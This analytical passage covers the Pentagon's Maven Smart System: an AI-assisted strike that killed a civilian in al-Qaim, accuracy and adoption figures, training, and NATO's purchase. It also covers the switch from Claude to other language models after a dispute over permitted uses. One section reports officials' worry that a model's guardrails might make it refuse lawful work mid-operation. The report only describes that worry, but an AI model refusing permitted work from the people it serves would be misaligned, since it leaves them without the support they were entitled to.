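A 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, died in al-Qaim that night. Two years later a joint investigation with The Independent, Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), identified him as a civilian whose death the US military had accepted. (Airwars is a group that tracks civilian harm in war.)

Abdul-Rahman's brother Anmar told CNN within days of the death that the strikes had set off the militia's stored rockets, which flew in all directions for about four hours. Abdul-Rahman had gone out to check on their father, and neighbours saw a stray rocket hit a car beside him. The 2026 investigation, for which Anmar was also interviewed, instead describes a strike on a parked car a few metres away. The first version is probably safer to rely on because it is earlier and because, according to Airwars' file on the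 incident, US forces also reported a secondary explosion.

The difference matters for judging the AI. If US forces had aimed at the car, a person or a system may have misidentified it. If a stray rocket killed him, the Americans may have correctly identified the weapons store but underestimated the danger of blowing it up beside a compound of some 440 houses. Finding objects in images does not measure that danger, and by Moore's account people were responsible for assessing it.

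The official admissions are hard to match to individual deaths. In December 2024 the US-led coalition said that two civilian deaths had "more likely than not" resulted from a US strike. Its statement covered al-Qaim and a place in Syria, so Airwars could not tell where the two people had died. In a review released in 2025, the Pentagon acknowledged one civilian casualty and said that officials had contacted the family. By then al-Rawi's family had received a letter of condolence, dated 29 January 2025, which did not explain how he died. Local authorities had counted al-Rawi as the only civilian among at least 16 people killed in al-Qaim, while other reports put the civilian dead there at up to three.

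When the investigators asked about AI, a Central Command spokesperson first said there was "no indication" that anyone had used it at any point in targeting, then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the 85 strikes Moore had described. The second answer leaves the first with little value as evidence. Airwars, which has reviewed hundreds of the military's civilian harm assessments, says they have not examined the technology used to choose targets.

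A record of this target's history ought to exist. People have told Manson that systems like MSS could improve accountability because they tag every piece of data, and the Department of Defense presentation *Apps for Decision Advantage* (2024) lists change tracking as an advantage of its new targeting tools. Either Central Command did not keep the history in a usable form, or nobody consulted it before answering.

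A US strike killed al-Rawi, and the US used Maven in preparing the wider operation. Nobody has shown that Maven found the target of the strike that killed him, or that a person would have chosen differently without Maven.

### Speed and accuracy

The best-known performance figures from this period come from *AI Warfare Is Already Here*, Manson's February 2024 Bloomberg article. York (2024) repeated the accuracy figures in *NYT*, a news item for the Kyiv Independent. Other figures came out later, some in Manson's book.

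| Measure | People without Maven | With Maven, or Maven alone | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets one officer could decide on in an hour | 30 | 80 | A senior targeting officer's estimate, early 2024 |
| Tanks correctly identified | 84% | About 60%, or 30% in snow | Bloomberg figures given by York, early 2024 |
| Detection scores in Ukraine before retraining | Not given | 10 to 30% | The Wire China, on early 2022 |
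| Targets the US could hit in a day | Under 100 | 1,000, or 5,000 with language models | An NGA official quoted by Manson, published 2026 |

The officer's estimate works out to 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes. At that rate, meeting the corps's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour would take 13 people who did nothing else. Airwars wrote in 2026 that Maven could already reach 1,000 an hour, but in 2024 Probasco called that rate the ultimate goal for soldiers and software together.

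His figure is one experienced person's estimate of how fast he could work, while the NGA official's is for what the whole US military could strike, so they can't be combined. The daily figures also depend on having enough aircraft and munitions. The February 2024 strikes don't test the daily figures, because about 85 targets is within the "under a hundred" a day that the official gave for the period before computer vision, and the planners had several days to prepare.

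Although the software identified fewer tanks than a soldier could, it was useful mostly because people didn't have time to look at all the images. Robert Work recalled in Breaking Defense's *‘Success begets challenges’* (2024) that before Maven, teams of seven working every day of the week could process about 15 percent of the drone video, and the rest was thrown away.

If 100 tanks were spread evenly through a set of images, analysts with time for 15 percent of the images would see 15 tanks and correctly identify about 13. If Maven searched all the images, it would flag about 60 tanks, and analysts who checked only those would confirm about 50. Even in snow, Maven would flag 30 and analysts would confirm about 25, nearly twice as many as they would find without it.

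This uses the 15 percent figure from drone video and assumes analysts have time to check everything the software flags. The published figures do not include false alarms, which could easily take up that time. The advantage also disappears when there are few enough images for people to examine them all, such as when they are studying one building before a strike. In those cases soldiers do better than the software, according to the 2024 figures.

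Accuracy could also drop in places that should have suited the models. Airwars reports that it can fall below 30 percent in deserts like western Iraq, where weather can abruptly change how the ground looks, and that foliage and decoys also cause problems. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* has since listed among Maven's achievements an improvement in accuracy to meet or exceed human detection. That may now be true for many objects, but a commander would need to know which ones and in what weather.

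### 13,000 accounts and 2,500 regular users

In August 2024 Rear Admiral Liam Hulin, Central Command's deputy director of operations, said the command had about 13,000 MSS accounts and that about 2,500 of their holders, or 19 percent, used the system regularly. That is an average of fewer than 120 regular users at each headquarters, counting the main one and more than 20 subordinate ones.

The share may have been low for reasons other than dislike of the software. Troops rotate out of the region and may leave accounts behind, and some staff only need to look something up occasionally. But Central Command was in the middle of a conflict, and a general who had helped create MSS had led it for more than two years, so other commands were unlikely to have a much higher share at that time. An estimate of adoption based on Central Command's accounts would have been about five times too high.

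For the regular users, much of the benefit had little to do with AI. Having 179 live data feeds in one place spared them much of the retyping between systems known as "swivel chair integration", in which a wrong digit could easily slip into a coordinate. The Department of Defense presentation credits shared data and automated workflows, and not computer vision, with cutting the time to nominate, submit and approve a dynamic target from days to hours. (A dynamic target is one that planners had not selected in advance, often because it moves.)

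Indo-Pacific Command, which would lead any war with China, was much harder to win over, though the Pentagon had begun Maven largely out of concern about China. Manson suggests that existing contracts and competing programs may have been part of the reason. The command also had no war under way and no commander championing Maven as Kurilla had.

Whitworth said in August 2024 that NGA was running many more models and producing many more detections with the same computing power as in 2017, and that the system had begun to slow down. He also worried about asking analysts to spend 15 percent of their day labeling images. He told Defense One (2025) that by May 2025 the delay between an object appearing and the software detecting it had fallen by 80 percent, even though the number of users had quadrupled in a year. He credited better models and the agency's foresight in buying enough computing power,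 but thought demand might outgrow the supply again.

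## 2024 to 2026: licences and training across the services and NATO

In May 2024, the Army awarded Palantir a five-year contract worth up to $480 million for Maven Smart System (MSS). *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reports that the company had been testing a prototype with a limited number of operators. The new contract covered thousands of users on the Joint Staff and at five of the eleven combatant commands: Central, European, Indo-Pacific, Northern and Transportation. Central Command gave its count of 13,000 accounts three months after the award.

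A second contract, worth up to $99.8 million over five years, followed in September 2024. Intelligence Community News' *Palantir expands Maven Smart System* reported, from a company statement, that the contract opened MSS to the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force and Marine Corps. The Army Research Laboratory, which had handled most of the money for developing MSS, also awarded this contract.

### Contract ceilings and money spent

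In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on the first contract by $795 million, to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. The ceiling is the most that government offices may order, though people often read it as the price of MSS. In this type of contract, called indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity, the two sides agree on terms first, and the government commits money only when it later places orders. If orders through 2029 came to $300 million, Palantir would get $300 million and the rest of the ceiling would lapse.

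An Army official said in DefenseScoop's *‘Growing demand’ sparks DOD to raise Palantir’s Maven contract* that the Army had raised the ceiling ahead of demand so that it could get licences faster when they were requested. "No acquisition decisions have been made," the official said. Officials would not say which units or commands would get them next.

The increase in the contract ceiling still suggests that the Pentagon expected to spend more each year. It averages almost $200 million for each of the four remaining years, compared with $96 million a year under the original ceiling. But it is a poor measure of adoption, because a ceiling only limits spending and doesn't show how many headquarters use the system.

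The Pentagon's orders are mostly for licences. Cameron Stanley, its AI chief, said in September 2026 that the department had been "standoffish" about renting software, and that he would rather pay for a licence and leave development to the company, Croxton reported. The department then receives new versions during the licence period, and no official has to decide whether an update counts as research or maintenance. The licence terms also determine who may use the software, and the Marine Corps is the best-documented example.

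### Which Marines could log in

The Marine Corps signed for a service-wide Maven Smart System licence on 15 August 2025, within five months of a request from I Marine Expeditionary Force, according to the U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Corps partners with Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2025). The force is based in California and is one of the Marines' three largest field formations.

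The dates in the U.S. Marine Corps' *Announcement of Maven Smart System Licensing for Marine Corps* (2025) suggest a longer wait. The formation's urgent need statement is dated "110924" and the headquarters approval "040325". The approval came in March 2025, so the second date must be 4 March, and the first is presumably 11 September 2024. If so, the contract came eleven months after the request and a little over five months after the approval. The Corps seems to have measured the wait from the approval.

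The press release also promised access to "all Marines", which the formal announcement narrowed a good deal. To get an account, a Marine had to belong to a listed command, or be attached to one, and already have an account on the military's Secret network. A logistics sergeant in the 1st Marine Division with a Secret account qualified. A colleague at the next desk without one did not. Reservists had to wait, unless they mobilised to support a unit that used MSS. Marines at the headquarters that serve the combatant commands generally got their access from those commands, under a different licence. (The announcement also described MSS as a program of record. At the time only NGA's part of Maven was one.)

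To sign up, a Marine registered for an NGA account on the Secret network, requested access to the MSS portal, and waited for a manual review. Marines who had heard nothing after two business days were to contact the technical representative assigned to their formation. The process was not difficult, but it was enough to put off someone who was only curious.

Units with a licence also need a connection to use MSS. The Marine Corps wanted the system to reach tactical units, which may be on an island with a weak radio link that an enemy is trying to jam. According to the Corps, a Marine team at the Army's Ivy Sting exercises was still working out how lower-level units could use MSS data with little bandwidth.

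From 1 October 2026 a new licence covered the same commands, plus the Reserve, on every network their people may use. A person familiar with the work told Vincent that these were the unclassified, Secret and Top Secret networks. Until then, the Marines had had MSS on only one network for thirteen and a half months. The Corps published the message nearly three weeks after the new terms took effect and didn't answer questions about the contract's value.

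Commands still had to name someone to lead implementation and identify that person's counterparts at the headquarters above and below their own. The Corps had promised an implementation plan in September 2025. In October 2026 it told units that an "updated" plan would come separately, so an earlier version probably exists, but Marines with new accounts did not yet have the current one.

### From written reports to structured data

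On 7 July 2026, before the wider licence arrived, the Corps moved its routine situation reports to ODIN, the Operational Data Integration Nexus, an application inside MSS. Units at every level used to write these reports as narrative documents, and each headquarters merged the reports from below into its own by hand. Units now enter structured data, which ODIN combines with information from existing databases on personnel, equipment and supplies in a dashboard, according to the U.S. Marine Corps (2026).

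This is stronger evidence of changed practice than the number of accounts, since a unit that ignores MSS can no longer file its report properly. It also shows that the rules lag behind the software. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Announcement of the Operational Data Integration Nexus (ODIN)* (2026) gave units fifteen days' notice of the change. The new order governing situation reports was still in draft, so for the time being Marines had to meet the old order's requirements through the new application. The instruction applied to the whole force, including the Reserve, almost three months before the licence did. The Corps may have found an interim fix for reservists.

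*Marines expand use of Maven with new AI operational reporting tool* (Terrill, 2026) reports that ODIN also replaces after-action reviews, but the Corps's own instructions still require units to send those reviews to the training command within 30 days. Units must also still submit their official histories as a single PDF with a signed cover page.

Under the same instructions, commanders "must activate their MSS licenses" and have key personnel do the same. The Corps had been paying for the licences for ten months by then, and the order suggests that most commanders were not yet logging in.

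*US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that about 5,500 Marines used MSS in the month before a summit on the system in August 2026. That is around 3 percent of an active-duty force of some 170,000. The percentage makes adoption look worse than it was, because many Marines have no Secret account and no reason to want one. But most or all of that month fell after the switch to ODIN, so the 5,500 must include people who logged in only to file a report. The number of regular users a year after the contract was probably well below 5,500.

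### Six hours for operators, forty for builders

The Marines improvised their training in 2025. New users could watch short videos on the Secret network or take an online NGA course. Units could ask their technical representatives for help, send people to NGA's headquarters in Virginia, or request a visiting team from NGA or Palantir. The Corps expected so many training requests that it put a central team, Project Dynamis, in charge of prioritizing them.

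The Army began building a standard curriculum in 2026. Its Mission Command Center of Excellence at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, held a week of instruction for trainers in late February. Mike Clowser, who led the work, told Stenson that units were getting MSS so fast that the Army had to hurry to teach soldiers how to use it. The plan for the schools covered three kinds of student:

- soldiers who operate the system, who would get an eight-hour practical course;
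- mid-career officers at the Command and General Staff College, where MSS would enter the core curriculum, along with those at the schools for advanced planners and future commanders;
- the technical workforce, who would learn to build things in MSS through the command's data academy.

The Army planned to combine all this into a single training plan as it made MSS a formal system of record. Until then, an officer could graduate from the staff college and first encounter MSS at their next unit.

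By June the operator course had shrunk to six hours, and senior leaders had a two-hour overview, according to the Mission Command Center of Excellence's *MCCoE Maven Smart System training prepares 166th RSG for upcoming missions* (2026). Six hours is very little for a system with this many functions, and the course covers the basics: reading the map and adding layers of data to it. Learning to operate the map could hardly have delayed anyone for long once a course existed, but the Army had no standard operator course until nearly two years after the May 2024 contract.

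Building applications in MSS is harder to teach. Its tools let someone with little programming knowledge connect a source of data, define what the data describes and make an application that displays it. A staff can use them to adapt the general platform to its own commander's questions, such as which trucks will need fuel tomorrow. In May 2026 instructors from 11 Army training centres, including some in Korea and Alaska, took the first pilot of the 40-hour builder course. If each centre then taught a class of 12 every week for 50 weeks, the Army would have about 6,600 builders after a year.

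Jacob Rodriguez, a trainer at Fort Bragg, said commanders now wanted soldiers to capture data and create data sets as well as maintain a map, but "a lot of the Soldiers don't have those kinds of skills" (Stenson, 2026, *MTC instructors develop advanced Maven Smart System skills*). Fort Bragg is home to the 18th Airborne Corps, which had used MSS for more than five years, so if soldiers there lack these skills, soldiers elsewhere are unlikely to have them. Another student on the course, a retired logistics officer, wanted to automate the writing of operations orders and thought MSS could probably do it. "I just don't know how to use it yet," he said. Both remarks appear in the Army's own publicity for the course, where the Army has every reason to be positive.

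Turnover makes the shortage worse. Trained officers move to other posts, and units hand their areas over to replacements that may be new to the system. In June 2026 trainers visited a support group in Puerto Rico that was about to replace another unit and did not have ready access to MSS. They taught 12 soldiers and copied the outgoing unit's dashboards for them, which the trainers estimated put the group months ahead. Before the visit, nobody in the group had known that they could train on the outgoing unit's products.

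As a partial answer, the Army is developing a ten-day advanced course that will give graduates an additional skill identifier, a code in a soldier's personnel record. Assignment officers could then use the code to find people who can build in MSS and avoid leaving a headquarters without any.

Even after training, a staff must work out how to operate once the software is in place. Stanley said that commanders who used to wait hours for a satellite image now get one in minutes with the detections already marked. A headquarters that still meets at fixed times to decide what the image shows will waste most of that gain. In his view, the most successful organisations have changed how they operate, while others have only automated what they did before. The Marines likewise told their units to expect repeated adjustments to data connections, displays and tactics, and left most of that work to each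 command.

### NATO buys a version of its own

NATO bought MSS five months before the Marines did. Its technology agency, NCIA, completed the purchase on 25 March 2025, six months after setting out the requirement, and called it one of the fastest procurements in NATO's history. When NCIA announced the purchase on 14 April, it expected Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations, to begin using the system within 30 days, according to its *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025).

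NATO more or less kept to this. The system first appeared in an exercise, Steadfast Deterrence, that May. But in August Colonel Arnel David, the American director of SHAPE's Task Force Maven, said the first real test would be another exercise, Steadfast Duel, later in the year. More than 100 people were still learning the system that August at NATO's exercise centre in Norway (Joint Warfare Centre, 2025). At a technical trial in the spring, NATO had planned to demonstrate MSS but not to test it formally alongside other systems.

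By late 2025 NATO was using MSS much more seriously. MSS was the main platform for combining warfighting systems in Steadfast Duel, which NCIA described as the first exercise to rehearse collective defence across the whole command structure. In November SHAPE held a four-day event for five teams chosen from 31 proposals. The teams had one day of training and then three days to build something useful (NCIA, 2025).

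In March 2026, SHAPE and the joint force command at Brunssum in the Netherlands had MSS, but the joint force command at Norfolk, Virginia, was not due to get it until April or May. Norfolk's deputy commander, Vice Admiral James Morley, said NATO was "at the foothills" of understanding what MSS could do (Rozouvan, 2026, *NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System by end of May*).

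On 22 June 2026, almost 15 months after the purchase, the system reached what NATO calls full technical operational capability. It met all of Allied Command Operations' requirements and had full security accreditation for the alliance's classified network. The software was ready for every intended use, but the subordinate headquarters still had more work to do to put it into service, according to the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). Rozouvan (2026), in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*, left out the word "technical", which marks this distinction.

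In SIGNAL Media's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*, David put the number of users at more than 10,000 but did not say how often they logged in. His team had eight people and was due to double. He planned to retire in early 2027, which would show how much of NATO's progress had depended on him.

### Why the later buyers moved faster

| Interval | Marine Corps | NATO |
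|---|---|---|
| Stated need to contract | 11 months | 6 months |
| Contract to first wide instructions or first use | 25 days, to sign-up instructions | About two months at most, in an exercise |
| Contract to access on all intended networks, or full accreditation | 13½ months | 15 months |

The Pentagon took about five years to go from the first version of the MSS map, in late 2018 or 2019, to the production contract in May 2024. Both later buyers had the software in wide use, or at least widely available, within two years of asking for it.

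Much of the difference comes from work the Marines did not have to repeat. The 18th Airborne Corps had spent years finding out which functions its soldiers needed, and Palantir had already built the shared data model and many of the connections to older systems. The Marines could also test a working system before buying a licence, which a first developer cannot do. They could borrow MSS for exercises and try it with a limited number of users in each of their three large formations.

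Later buyers also had an easier time with contracts. NATO's members agreed to buy from Palantir without a competition, which a SHAPE representative justified by saying that Maven was already "active and proven" in nine NATO nations (Rozouvan 2025, *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven*). In 2017 Maven's founders had to run a competition because there was no proven product to choose. The Marines worked with the Army Research Laboratory and probably used its existing September 2024 contract, which covered all the services.

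Accreditation caused some of the remaining delays. Stanley has said that it could take 18 months to get from a call for proposals to permission to run on a Pentagon network. The Marines skipped most of this on the Secret network by logging in to a portal that NGA already hosted there. NATO wanted its own installation on its own servers, which its security officials had to approve. David said they granted authority to operate in under six months, a record by his account, and full accreditation came later. His team also connected 15 systems in less than a year, according to AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026).

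Buying a finished product removes most of the development time and some of the contracting time. It saves much less time on training and local procedures, which every headquarters has to work through with its own people. The Marine Corps had its licence in August 2025, and in June 2026 it was still reminding commanders to activate it.

The quick purchase may also cause problems later. The lower house of the Dutch parliament has called for an alternative to Palantir within two years, and the French Army has tested a rival system, Arcadia, at a NATO exercise. General Patrick Justel, the army's deputy chief of staff, asked whether France should "adopt Maven blindly" or look for something else. David responds to such worries by pointing out that NATO owns its data, keeps it in its own data centre and controls every software update. A Palantir employee went further, saying that the alliance owns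 all the software. That is hard to reconcile with Palantir's usual practice, which is to keep ownership of its core platform and license it to customers. She may have meant NATO's installation and the applications its staff have built. If NATO stopped using the system, it would have to rebuild those applications elsewhere, as the Pentagon would, and retrain several thousand people.

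## 2024 to 2026: adding and replacing language models

NATO and the Marine Corps could adopt Maven Smart System (MSS) quickly because earlier users had done much of the work. Earlier work also helped Palantir quickly add large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to answer questions and write. When these models arrived, the company already had a platform, a Pentagon contract and a place to run software on classified networks. Until early 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the only large language model on those networks.

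### From public release to war in three years

Anthropic first sold Claude in March 2023. In November 2024, according to CSIS, Palantir announced that it would bring Claude to classified networks through its Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP), which connects MSS to language models. Palantir ran AIP on Amazon servers that the Pentagon had already accredited at Impact Level 6, which covers information up to Secret. Anthropic could therefore rely on approvals that other companies had obtained.

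| Step | Date | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| First commercial release of Claude | March 2023 | |
| Partnership to offer Claude on classified networks | November 2024 | 20 months |
| NATO announces its purchase of MSS with language models, vendor unnamed | April 2025 | 5 months |
| First reported use of Claude in an operation | January 2026 | 9 months |
| Reported use through MSS in the Iran war | By early March 2026 | 2 months |

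Nobody has published the date on which MSS users first got Claude. US forces used Claude in the January raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, but through an unspecified Palantir system that may not have been MSS. Fortune (2026) dates the raid to early January, while CSIS gives February, probably because the press reported Claude's part in it that month. CSIS is more specific about Iran, writing that the Pentagon used Claude there through MSS. *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) also reports Claude's use in Iran, citing a CBS News report on 5 March.

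Claude took at most 14 months to go from classified hosting to use in a real operation. It may well have taken less, because analysts could have used it for routine intelligence work in 2025 without this being reported. Computer vision took almost seven years to go from Maven's founding memo to an American strike that officials acknowledged. But Maven's founders had to collect and label the video and build the computers, while Anthropic had already trained Claude at its own expense and MSS already had users and data.

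The longest wait came before November 2024, and it was not due to the models' age. The partnership covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released that June, so a model less than five months old could go onto a Secret network once someone had arranged a way to deploy it there.

### What language models do in MSS

Suppose a staff officer asks which missile launchers have moved near a port since Monday. In a typical system, the software sends a language model the question and a description of the data the officer is allowed to see. The language model turns the question into a search, the software runs it, and the language model writes up the results. MSS suited this approach because its shared data model already stored launchers, positions and times in a consistent form.

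| Function | Best public evidence |
|---|---|
| Answering questions about data and uploaded documents | Palantir's documentation, and officials' remarks about what users prefer |
| Finding patterns in detections over time | A former NGA official's description |
| Drafting courses of action | Palantir's demonstrations, and the same former official |
| Handling requests to share intelligence with allies | Palantir's documentation |

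The documentation, which CSIS has read but Palantir has not published, describes several tools. Maven Threads analyses documents that users upload, Maven Agent Studio provides assistants that draw on an organisation's own information, and Maven Logic lets people build functions on top of a language model without writing code. Another tool helps with foreign disclosure, the slow process of deciding which intelligence an ally may see. It tracks requests, sends out what officials may release, and lets a language model search a library of disclosure policy.

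Documentation shows that a tool exists, but not how many people use it. There is better evidence that people used Maven's language models for plain questions and answers, because by September 2026 officials were describing which models users liked and which they found fast.

The evidence that language models have been used to draft courses of action is weaker. In 2023, Palantir demonstrated features it planned to build, showing an analyst who asked an assistant about the battlefield, received several proposed plans and advanced one from the same screen. A Palantir blog post from March 2026 gave an illustrative example of an assistant that took detections from drone sensors and recommended next steps. Sean Batir, who was NGA's chief technology officer for Maven until 2025, told Manson that language models could help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions, develop courses of action and find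 patterns across thousands of detections, but he was describing the models' capabilities rather than a particular operation.

Reports from the Iran war establish that forces used Claude but give less detail about its tasks. BBC sources said that it helped sort satellite images and drone footage and identify potential targets, according to *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026), a summary on a Taiwanese news site. This account may confuse Claude with Maven's computer-vision models. Claude can also read images, but it more likely worked with records of what those models detected, as in Palantir's examples.

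An analyst can check a detection box against the image underneath it in a few seconds. A language model's paragraph summarising 3,000 detections is harder to check, because the analyst would have to go back to many of them and the model can leave out an important one.

In an October 2026 television interview, Palantir's Shyam Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person with AI could now do it in four hours (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Assuming 40-hour weeks, that is a fall from 4,000 hours of work to four. Palantir sells the software, and Sankar's figure does not separate the effect of the language models from that of the older tools that match weapons to targets. It presumably also leaves out the people who found and approved the targets beforehand.

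### The dispute over permitted uses

Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", in the words of a court opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, told officials to put "any lawful use" into the Pentagon's AI contracts, which would have removed both prohibitions.

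The Venezuela raid made the disagreement worse. Anthropic asked Palantir whether the operation had used its AI. Anthropic called the question routine, but the Pentagon and Palantir saw it as a possible threat to their access. Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, recalled worrying that the software might go down, or that a guardrail might make it refuse, in the middle of the next such operation, Fortune reported. He took this concern to Hegseth, and the Pentagon's leaders realised how much they depended on a single supplier.

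The Pentagon said that the law and the military should decide how to use a tool the military had bought. Its statement in Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) said that a vendor that restricted lawful uses would be inserting itself into the chain of command. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered that the two exceptions concerned broad areas of use and gave the company no part in operational decisions. Anthropic also argued that current models were too unreliable to run weapons that choose and fire at targets without a person, and could endanger American troops and civilians.

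Michael's fear that Claude would refuse a request was partly separate from the dispute over contract terms. Deleting a clause does not retrain a model, so Claude could have refused under either version of the contract. A second supplier would have reduced the risk of an outage even if the two sides never agreed on the clause. The Pentagon's case is stronger on who should set limits on a lawful military operation. Anthropic's best reply on that point was about reliability, which officials could have tested.

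On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him three days to accept the new terms. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, as Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reported. Hegseth then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and said that no military contractor could do any business with it. He allowed six months for Anthropic to hand over its services to another provider. OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*

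The Pentagon formalized the designation on 3 March. On 6 March its chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed as soon as practical, and within 180 days (by 2 September) at the latest. Forces that used Claude against Iran in the meantime were within this phase-out period, so headlines saying they used it "despite" a ban were somewhat misleading.

### Seven months to remove Claude

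The Pentagon gave itself six months to replace Anthropic during a war, three months less than Google had given it to find another company in 2018. In early March, sources told Reuters that MSS contained many prompts and workflows built with Claude, and that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software (The Star, *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*, 2026).

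Google and SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, also reached agreements that spring to put their models on classified networks. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that on 8 June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements. By 10 September Michael had told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved, and that all the work on MSS and other Palantir systems had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). If both accounts are right, MSS probably switched models in the early summer, three to five months after Trump's order.

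This is harder to reconcile with the BBC's report on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. The BBC's sources said the military had used the model until early that month, including for operations against Iran. Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a Spanish version of the story, links the Pentagon's use of Claude to Maven. Michael may have considered the replacement in MSS complete once users had new models, even if some background workflows still used Claude. Or the military may have still been using Claude in other systems that supply intelligence to MSS. The Pentagon stopped using Claude about a month after its deadline and a little over seven months after the president's order.

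Michael said Maven's users now had newer versions of ChatGPT, which they liked "a lot better" than Claude. He said they also had xAI's Grok, which they found much faster than the other two. In October, Sankar gave a longer list for the Pentagon as a whole: models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, which customers can download and run themselves. Application developers choose among them.

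### Can Palantir swap in any model?

Palantir describes its software as model-agnostic, meaning it can work with many language models. Sankar said the Pentagon had replaced Claude with no operational impact. Michael had complained in the spring that other models were hard to add to classified systems, but he and Sankar were mostly talking about different parts of the job.

Palantir controls the connection between its software and a model. If two models are already running on the same network, engineers can redirect requests from one to the other, and Scientific American's estimate that a swap takes minutes seems reasonable for this step. Customers of Palantir's commercial products pick models from a catalogue.

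For a long time, only one frontier model was available on the classified networks. OpenAI, Google and xAI also had Pentagon contracts, but their models served unclassified users. Another company's model had to pass security checks and be installed on protected servers before anyone could redirect requests to it. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, said in March 2026 that the company's products were integrated with Anthropic and would "probably" work with other language models in future.

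Someone then has to test the workflows. Suppose an application uses a model to extract a unit's name, its position and a time from a report, in that order. Developers have adjusted the instructions until Claude does this reliably. Another model may put the time first, or add a polite sentence that the next program cannot process. Fixing one such fault is easy, but finding them all in software that supports a war takes time. A former defense official told the BBC that these tools were not plug-and-play and that removing one would be "painful".

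A user who has spent a year learning how to phrase questions for Claude, and which of its answers to distrust, also has to relearn much of this for a new model. Scientific American expected this retraining to take far longer than the technical swap.

The record supports a modest version of Palantir's claim. Michael says the company's systems changed models months before the last of the Pentagon's other classified work did, as one would expect if a separate layer for models made them easier to replace. But the change still took months, and Sankar's claim of "no operational impact" comes from a supplier with a contract to protect. Neither he nor Michael has published error rates from before and after the change. The next replacement should be quicker, because several models are now on the classified networks.

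### What the courts decided

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in Northern California ruled for the company and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Her order permanently blocked the measures in her case, including the ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic. The Pentagon could still stop using Claude and choose another provider (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

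On 25 September the appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon under the other law, a 2018 act on the security of government purchases. The majority found "ample support" for the conclusion that keeping Claude in the department's information systems posed a national-security risk. Anthropic was weighing its options after the ruling (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

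Together, the rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and contractors' work on them, but limit its power to punish Anthropic elsewhere. Neither ruling changed which model MSS users worked with. According to Michael, they had switched before Lin ruled. Her order would not have required anyone to switch back.

### How old the models are

Michael said he also wanted several suppliers because the leading model could change from month to month, and the Pentagon's only model might have been one that "hadn't kept up with the frontier". Officials have not said which versions of ChatGPT, Grok or Gemini run on the classified networks, so outsiders cannot calculate the current gap as they can for November 2024. A model that arrived in June and got no updates would have been at least three months old by September. Michael's mention of "newer versions" suggests that updates arrive,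 but doesn't show how soon after the public release.

The age of the model may matter less than what users are allowed to do with it. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official was complaining about GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for general office use, which could not connect to other software, read an inbox or build agents (programs that carry out a series of steps on their own). A brand-new model under the same restrictions would have saved little of that time. The time comparison is one person's estimate, and the gap is probably smaller for MSS users, who have tools for building assistants.

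### The shortage of secure computing

Running several models also takes more computing than running one. A large model occupies the memory of many processors while it is available, even when nobody is using it. If a classified data centre has room for four copies of a model and its managers install four different models, each has a quarter of the capacity, and the popular one may become slow. A commercial company could rent more machines the same day, but the Pentagon cannot send classified data to ordinary commercial servers, so it has to find room in buildings and on networks that meet its security rules.

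James Mazol, Michael's deputy, called computing one of the department's biggest challenges in September 2026, when MSS had passed 100,000 users. At the conference Harper covered, he said the department could not use commercial data centres to train a model on classified data either. Developers who want a model to learn from classified intelligence reports must therefore wait for secure processors, even if a commercial centre has suitable machines available.

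The Pentagon has proposed a program called AI Arsenal to address this. It would pay for "sovereign" data centres that the government owns and contractors operate, an arrangement the United States has long used for ammunition plants. Mazol also wanted computing capacity in the regions where the military expects to fight, and small data centres in containers for troops near the front. Maven had tried something similar to the containers years earlier, when one of its contracts paid for the portable data centre in Kuwait.

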